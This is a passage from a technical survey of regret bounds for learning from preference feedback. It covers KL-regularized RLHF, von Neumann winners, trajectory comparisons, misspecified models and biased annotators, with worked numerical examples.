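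In general zero-sum games, requiring the last policy to be good can slow learning. Fiegel and colleagues study two players who learn separately and don't see each other's actions. The average policies can approach equilibrium at a rate of $T^{-1/2}$, but the last policies can approach it no faster than $T^{-1/4}$. With constants of 1, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds at the first rate and 100 million at the second. This happens because a player close to its equilibrium makes the opponent's actions nearly equal in value, which leaves the opponent little to learn from. An RLHF learner sees both responses, so this lower bound doesn't apply to it.

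The proof by Ji and colleagues also shows that any method needs at least on the order of $\eta K/\varepsilon$ observations to find a single policy with a gap of $\varepsilon$. A regret lower bound doesn't imply such a limit in general, since a learner might incur high regret while exploring and then choose a good policy, but this proof bounds the loss in each late round separately. By the argument above, the limit also holds for comparisons.

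Reaching an unregularized gap of $\varepsilon$ through the conversion requires a large $\eta$. If half of $\varepsilon$ is allowed for the added term, then $\eta=\frac2\varepsilon\log\frac1{p_{min}}$. For ten equally likely responses and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this gives $\eta=46$. With $d=230$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, a bonus method is then guaranteed to reach the target on average after about 90,000 comparisons. The guarantee for greedy sampling contains $e^{138}$, or about $10^{60}$.

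## Multi-step tasks, wrong models and unreliable feedback

All the bounds so far assume that each response is a single action, that realizability holds, and that each annotator's answer is a random draw from $P^*$. Multi-step tasks are still learnable, but their bounds are much larger. Wrong models and biased annotators are a more serious problem, because they make regret grow linearly in $T$ unless the error fades over time.

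### Preferences over whole trajectories

In a multi-step task, the learner sees a state, takes an action and moves to a new state with unknown probabilities. The states and actions over $H$ steps form a trajectory, and an annotator compares two trajectories. Text generation is still a single-step problem if the learner writes all the text itself, because the whole text counts as one action. It becomes multi-step when users or software tools send replies that the learner doesn't control.

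Treating each turn of a conversation as a separate prompt means that the prompts no longer come from a fixed distribution, because the learner's earlier turns influence them. The win rate on individual turns might rise while the win rate on whole conversations stays flat.

Random replies also weaken the likelihood-ratio bound. At each step, the best reply still keeps every action's probability within a factor of $e^{\eta}$ of its probability under $\pi_{ref}$. In a deterministic environment, most of these factors cancel over the trajectory, leaving at most $e^{\eta}$ overall. With random transitions they may not cancel, so the ratio for a whole trajectory is only guaranteed to be at most $e^{\eta H}$. A greedy bound that relied on this ratio would have $H$ in the exponent.

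Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, avoid the issue by leaving out the KL penalty and turning the problem into a two-player game. Each player acts in its own copy of the task and sees only its own states and actions. At the end, the first player receives a payoff equal to the probability that its trajectory is preferred to the second player's. Any equilibrium of this game gives a von Neumann winner of the original problem, which is a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy. The reduction holds for general preferences, including cyclic ones.

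When the preference depends only on the two final states, the game is fairly easy to solve. Each player runs a standard algorithm for tasks whose rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes. After each comparison, one player receives the annotator's bit $y$ as its final reward and the other receives $1-y$. If each player's regret against the best fixed policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes, their average policies approach equilibrium. When the preference depends on the whole trajectory, Wang, Liu and Jin instead use an optimistic algorithm that keeps separate lists of candidate models for the environment and the preferences.

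| Preference depends on | Environment | Comparisons for a duality gap of $\varepsilon$, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Final states | $S$ states, $A$ actions | $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Final states | linear in $d$ features | $d^7H^{14}/\varepsilon^7$ |
| Whole trajectories | finite lists of candidates | $(d_P\,n\log N_P + d_M\log N_M)/\varepsilon^2$ |

In the last row, $N_P$ and $N_M$ count the candidate environments and preference functions, $d_P$ and $d_M$ are their eluder-type dimensions, and $n$ is the number of exploring policies. The preference part has the same form as in the single-turn square-root bound, so the rest of the bound comes from not knowing the environment.

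For a language model, the first row covers any preference between finished conversations, because the state contains all the text so far and the preference therefore depends only on the final states. But $S$ is then the number of possible conversations, which makes the bound useless. Even a toy task with 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps needs $10^{10}$ comparisons for $\varepsilon=0.1$, with constants set to 1. The linear version with ten features needs $10^{28}$.

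These theorems guarantee one good policy at the end of training but don't bound the gap in each round. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, had already proved a regret bound of order $\sqrt T$ for general trajectory preferences, but with a weaker definition of regret that compares the learner's policies only with a von Neumann winner, not with each policy's strongest opponent. In the three-response cycle, the von Neumann winner beats every policy exactly half the time, so even "always answer A" has zero regret. Wang, Liu and Jin add that the algorithm in *Human-in-the-loop* is computationally inefficient in general, even with few states.

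### When hidden rewards exist

With random outcomes, a von Neumann winner may differ from the policy with the highest expected reward. Suppose one policy always earns a reward of 1, and another earns 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0. The second has the higher average, 3 against 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, the safe policy wins about 51% of comparisons between the two:

$$0.7\,\sigma(1)+0.3\,\sigma(-9)\approx 0.512.$$

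So a practitioner who trains an agent on win rates may get one that avoids gambles worth taking.

For preferences that do come from rewards, Wang, Liu and Jin give a simpler reduction. An ordinary reward-based algorithm requests a reward for each trajectory from an interface. If the interface's candidate reward functions give nearly the same value, it returns that value. Otherwise, it asks annotators to compare the trajectory with a fixed one. The number of annotator queries depends on the complexity of the reward class and the accuracy required, but not on the number of episodes, which saves money when annotation costs much more than running episodes.

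Mao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL*, prove regret of order $\sqrt T$ for trajectory comparisons with general function classes. They replace the eluder dimension with one that accounts for both long trajectories and pairwise feedback. When transitions and rewards are linear in $d$ features, their bound is

$$\tilde O\Big(dH\sqrt T\,\max\{H^{3/2},\,1/\kappa\}\Big),$$

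where $\kappa$ is a constant of the problem. Their abstract compares this rate with reward-based learning and makes no claim about cyclic preferences, so the result is best read as one for hidden rewards.

In this literature, constants like $\kappa$ usually measure how flat the link function gets, and *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a linear preference model avoids them. If $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve and total rewards can differ by 10, then $1/\kappa$ is about 22,000. By comparison, $H^{3/2}$ is about 32 for a ten-step task. Long tasks can easily produce such differences in total reward because their rewards add up. Comparisons between very unequal trajectories reveal little about the size of the difference.

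### Logarithmic regret without an exponential factor

*Achieving Logarithmic Regret in KL-Regularized Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nayak, Yang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) uses KL regularization to get logarithmic regret. None of the multi-step results above benefits from such regularization. The paper first treats matrix games, in which each player takes one action, and then extends the method to games with several steps.

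Their matrix-game algorithm is called OMG (Optimistic Matrix Game). In the preference game, each round works as follows:

1. Fit the preferences by regularized least squares and let $\pi_t$ be the equilibrium of the fitted game.
2. Add an uncertainty bonus $w_t(a,b)$ to every fitted win probability, and let $\tilde\pi_t$ be the best reply to $\pi_t$ under these optimistic probabilities.
3. Compare a response from $\tilde\pi_t$ with one from $\pi_t$.

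The third step, best-response sampling, uses $\tilde\pi_t$ to find responses that could plausibly beat the main policy. The enhancer in the square-root algorithm was used to find the most uncertain comparison instead. In a general game, the algorithm runs a best-response search for each player, but in a preference game the two searches are symmetric.

A short calculation shows why this removes the factor $e^\eta$ from the greedy bound. It follows the proof by Nayak and colleagues, with the constants worked out. Let $u(a)$ be the true probability that $a$ beats a draw from $\pi_t$, let $\hat u(a)$ be the fitted one, and let $\bar w(a)$ be the average bonus of $a$ against $\pi_t$. With high probability, $|u-\hat u|\le\bar w$. Three policies are then best replies to $\pi_t$ under different scores:

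$$\pi_t\propto\pi_{ref}\,e^{\eta\hat u},\qquad \tilde\pi_t\propto\pi_{ref}\,e^{\eta(\hat u+\bar w)},\qquad \pi_t^\dagger\propto\pi_{ref}\,e^{\eta u}.$$

By the swap identity, the gap is the amount by which the strongest opponent's value exceeds 1/2, so

$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi_t)=\big[J(\pi_t^\dagger,\pi_t)-J(\tilde\pi_t,\pi_t)\big]+\big[J(\tilde\pi_t,\pi_t)-J(\pi_t,\pi_t)\big].$$

The Taylor argument from the greedy proof makes the first bracket equal to $\eta/2$ times the variance of the overestimate $\hat u+\bar w-u$, under some policy on the path from $\pi_t^\dagger$ to $\tilde\pi_t$. The overestimate is never negative. Moving along the path shifts probability towards responses with larger overestimates, so their mean square is largest at $\tilde\pi_t$. Since the overestimate is at most $2\bar w$, the first bracket is at most $2\eta\,\mathbb E_{\tilde\pi_t}[\bar w^2]$. Differentiating along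 the path from $\pi_t$ to $\tilde\pi_t$ gives a limit of $1.5\eta\,\mathbb E_{\tilde\pi_t}[\bar w^2]$ for the second, and therefore

$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi_t)\le 3.5\,\eta\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\tilde\pi_t,\;b\sim\pi_t}\big[w_t(a,b)^2\big].$$

This average is over exactly the comparisons the algorithm makes. The exponential factor in the greedy proof came from having to switch from an unknown policy to $\pi_{ref}$ at this point.

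For payoffs that are linear in $d$ known features, the squared bonuses add up to order $d^2(\log T)^2$, and the regret is at most of order

$$\min\big\{\eta\,d^2(\log T)^2,\;\;d\sqrt T\,\log T\big\}.$$

Because the theorem allows any noisy payoff matrix, and an annotator's binary label is a noisy observation of a win probability, the theorem covers linear general preferences for a single prompt, including cyclic ones. But the constants are large. For ten features and small $\eta$, the logarithmic bound above takes one to two million rounds to fall below $\eta T/8$, the limit for a learner that never trains.

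### Superoptimistic bonuses

For multi-step tasks, Nayak and colleagues use Markov games, in which both players act in a shared state and receive a numeric reward at every step. Each player also incurs a KL penalty at every step. The matrix-game argument has two problems in this setting.

The first is that values can become arbitrarily large. A player gains whatever its opponent loses in penalties, so it can try to steer the game towards states where the opponent strays far from its reference policy. The algorithm, SOMG (Super-Optimistic Markov Game), keeps the values bounded by setting both main policies to the equilibrium of the fitted game at each step. At that equilibrium, neither player's penalty at a step exceeds the number of steps left, which limits the values to order $H^2$.

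The other problem is that the proof requires the optimistic value to exceed the ordinary estimate by at least half of its distance from the true value of the main policy. This always holds in a matrix game, because the two estimates differ by exactly the bonus. In a Markov game, the algorithm fits them to different predictions of future value, so their errors differ too. SOMG therefore uses a "superoptimistic" bonus, which adds twice the error bound of the ordinary estimate to the usual bonus.

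When transitions and rewards are both linear in $d$ known features, the resulting regret is at most of order

$$\min\big\{\eta\,d^3H^7(\log T)^2,\;\;d^{3/2}H^3\sqrt T\,\log T\big\},$$

apart from some terms inside the logarithms. The logarithmic bound is linear in $\eta$, with no exponential factor, but the power of $H$ is costly. Ignoring logarithms, it becomes smaller than the square-root bound after about $\eta^2d^3H^8$ episodes. With ten features, five steps and $\eta=1$, that is nearly 400 million.

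Nayak and colleagues' matrix-game theorem applies to general preferences, but their logarithmic bound for multi-step games is for numeric rewards and does not cover preferences between trajectories. One could try to encode such preferences by setting every reward to zero except the last and using the annotator's bit there. But the players in a Markov game see the shared state, which would have to contain both unfinished trajectories. In the cycle, a player who commits to A at the first step would then face an opponent who sees this and answers C. In practice, each response is generated without access to the other, which is why Wang, Liu and Jin restrict each player to its own copy of the task.

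### When the true function is not on the list

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, study what happens without realizability. They assume numeric rewards between 0 and 1 and leave preference feedback to future work. Their measure of misspecification is the largest error of the best candidate:

$$\zeta=\min_{R}\;\max_{x,a}\;|R(x,a)-R^*(x,a)|.$$

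Their algorithm fits a reward function by least squares, adds an uncertainty bonus plus $\zeta$ itself, and plays the KL-regularized optimal policy for the result. The published bound is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=O\Big(\eta\,\big[d\log(NT/\delta)+T\zeta^2\big]\Big),$$

where $d$ is the eluder dimension. With $\zeta=0$ this is the known logarithmic bound. With any fixed $\zeta>0$ it is linear in T, and the error enters as a square because, under KL regularization, the shortfall is quadratic in the reward error.

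The misspecification term in this bound is too small, as an original example shows. Take $k$ responses whose feature vectors $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_k$ are nearly perpendicular unit vectors in $m$ dimensions, with pairwise inner products of at most $2\sqrt{\log k/m}$ in absolute value. Rescaled random vectors of plus and minus signs can satisfy this. Candidate $i$ predicts the reward $\frac12+\frac12\langle\phi_i,\phi_j\rangle$ for response $j$. The true reward is 1 for one response and 1/2 for all others. The best candidate is then wrong by at most $\zeta=\sqrt{\log k/m}$.

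Trying an ordinary response shows only that it isn't the good one, so any learner needs on the order of $k$ tries to find the good one. With a uniform reference policy and $\eta=4\log k$, the learner loses about 0.25 per round until then. But the bound's $\eta\zeta^2$ term is only $4(\log k)^2/m$. For $k=10^{20}$ responses and $m=10^6$ features, this is 0.008, and after $10^{15}$ rounds the bound's other term adds less than 0.001 per round. Adding more features and responses can make the ratio of the actual loss to the bound arbitrarily large, so no constant factor can correct the bound.

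The proof uses a confidence set whose width is logarithmic in T, although a wrong model can fit the past data worse than that by about $T\zeta^2$. Widening the set accordingly gives

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=O\Big(\eta\,d\,\big[\log(NT/\delta)+T\zeta^2\big]\Big).$$

The correction changes when the linear term starts to dominate. For a million candidates, $\delta=0.01$, $d=230$ and $\zeta=0.1$, it dominates after about 730,000 rounds in the published bound and after 2,600 in the corrected one. With $\zeta=0.01$, it dominates after about 310,000 rounds in the corrected bound.

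For tasks with $H$ steps, Hong and colleagues give a bound of order $\eta H^2d+\eta H^3T\zeta^2$, up to logarithms. The candidates must approximate the reward plus the predicted future value at every step. The example above is the case $H=1$, so this bound needs a similar correction. With ten steps, the factor $H^3$ multiplies the misspecification term by 1,000. The algorithm also needs $\zeta$ as an input, though Hong and colleagues suggest running it with several guesses and choosing among them.

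### A wrong model of preferences

The earlier formulas give a simple version for general preferences. Suppose the learner plays the equilibrium of a candidate whose win probabilities are all within $\zeta$ of the truth. The variance formula limits the gap to $\eta\zeta^2/2$, and the first inequality in the square-root proof limits it to $\zeta$. So

$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi_t)\le\min\big\{\tfrac12\eta\zeta^2,\;\zeta\big\}.$$

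Weak regularization therefore can't turn a small error into a large gap, provided that the learner finds a candidate this accurate.

If the list contains only Bradley-Terry models and the true preferences form the three-response cycle, $\zeta$ is 0.3, because any such model gives at least one of the three winners a probability of 0.5 or less. The fitted model can have a much larger error, because the fit depends on which pairs the data contain.

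Suppose the learner refits a Bradley-Terry model to recent comparisons only, with $\eta=10$ and a uniform reference policy. If the current policy mostly answers A, then A beats B and C beats A in the recent data, so the next policy mostly answers C. For the same reason, the one after that mostly answers B, and then the learner returns to A. A practitioner could easily mistake this cycle for progress, because each new policy wins roughly 75% of its comparisons with the one before, even though each has a gap of about 0.25. Comparing every checkpoint with several older ones would reveal the cycle.

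A wrong link function is a milder kind of misspecification. Wang, Liu and Jin prove that if the link is unknown, comparisons may not determine the policy with the highest expected reward. In the earlier gamble, the large prize could be worth 10 or 2, and with a suitable link for each value, both would produce the same win probabilities. But the gamble is better on average if the prize is worth 10 and worse if it is worth 2. The von Neumann winner doesn't have this problem because it depends only on win probabilities. *Sign-SZPO*, by Zhang and Ying, gives a learning method for an unknown link, but it still assumes that preferences come from the returns of the two trajectories.

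### Annotators who are systematically wrong

Random noise in the answers is already part of the model, but systematic errors are not. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, assume that $M$ sources label every comparison. These could be annotators, experts or reward models. An ideal source would prefer the learner's trajectory to one from a reference policy with probability $p_t^*$, which comes from hidden rewards through a known link. Source $m$ uses $p_t^m$ instead, and its total deviation is limited:

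$$\sum_{t=1}^T|p_t^m-p_t^*|\le\omega\qquad\text{for every source } m.$$

When the transitions are known, their algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{T/M}+\omega$, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on the number of features. The algorithm gives less weight to comparisons the model was very uncertain about, because errors in those comparisons do the most damage.

The term $\omega$ is unavoidable. In the proof, one of two actions is better by $\omega/T$, but every source answers at random. This deviation stays within the budget and hides which action is better, so a learner picks the wrong one half the time and loses about $\omega/2$. Pooling the labels and ignoring the bias can raise regret to order $\omega\sqrt T$. For a million comparisons and $\omega=100$, $\omega\sqrt T$ is 100,000, compared with 100 for the $\omega$ term.

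Adding sources helps only until the bias dominates. With four sources and a million comparisons, $\sqrt{T/M}$ is 500, so the bias dominates once a source's average deviation exceeds 0.0005. An annotator with a steady bias of 1% is well above this threshold, with $\omega=10{,}000$. If the transitions are unknown, the bound also contains a term of order $\sqrt T$ that doesn't shrink with $M$, because labeling the same trajectory more times provides no new information about the environment.

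Shi and colleagues don't cover cyclic preferences, and their regret measures the win rate against one fixed reference policy instead of the strongest opponent. But their budget also works with general preferences in the single-turn setting, by another original calculation. Average the $M$ labels for each comparison, and let $\omega$ now be the total deviation of this average from $P^*$. If $\hat P$ is the least-squares fit, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

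$$\sum_i\big(\hat P(x_i,a_i,b_i)-P^*(x_i,a_i,b_i)\big)^2\le\frac2M\log\frac N\delta+4\omega.$$

The noise contributes the first term. The bias contributes the second, since no prediction error exceeds 1. Using this wider confidence set in the best-response argument gives regret of order

$$\eta\,d\,\Big[\frac1M\log\frac{NT}\delta+\omega\Big].$$

Averaging the annotators' labels avoids counting disagreement as error. The first section described three groups of annotators whose consistent rankings combine into a cycle. Suppose one annotator from each group labels every comparison, and $P^*$ is the preferences of the whole population. If the three pairs are equally common, each annotator deviates from $P^*$ by 4/9 on average, so a separate budget for each source would be linear in T. But the average of their labels equals $P^*$, so $\omega$ is zero. This requires the mix of annotators to match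 the population whose preferences matter.

A permanent bias in the annotators' average preferences has the same effect as a wrong model. If those averages differ from the truth by 0.05 everywhere, the learner converges to the annotators' preferences, and its gap can stay as high as $\min\{0.00125\,\eta,\,0.05\}$. Its accuracy on new labels from the same annotators would still be high, so the problem would show up only in comparisons judged by someone else.

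Preferences may also change during training. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) lets them vary arbitrarily between episodes and doesn't assume that they come from rewards. The learner compares two actions in every state it visits. Regret is measured using Borda scores, where an action's score is its average win rate against a random action. With known transitions, $S$ states, $K$ actions and $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, the best possible regret is of order $(H^3SK)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors and capped at $HT$. For ten steps, 100 states, ten actions and a million episodes, the formula gives about 1 per episode out of a possible 10. A policy with low regret by this measure can still lose most of its comparisons with a particular opponent.
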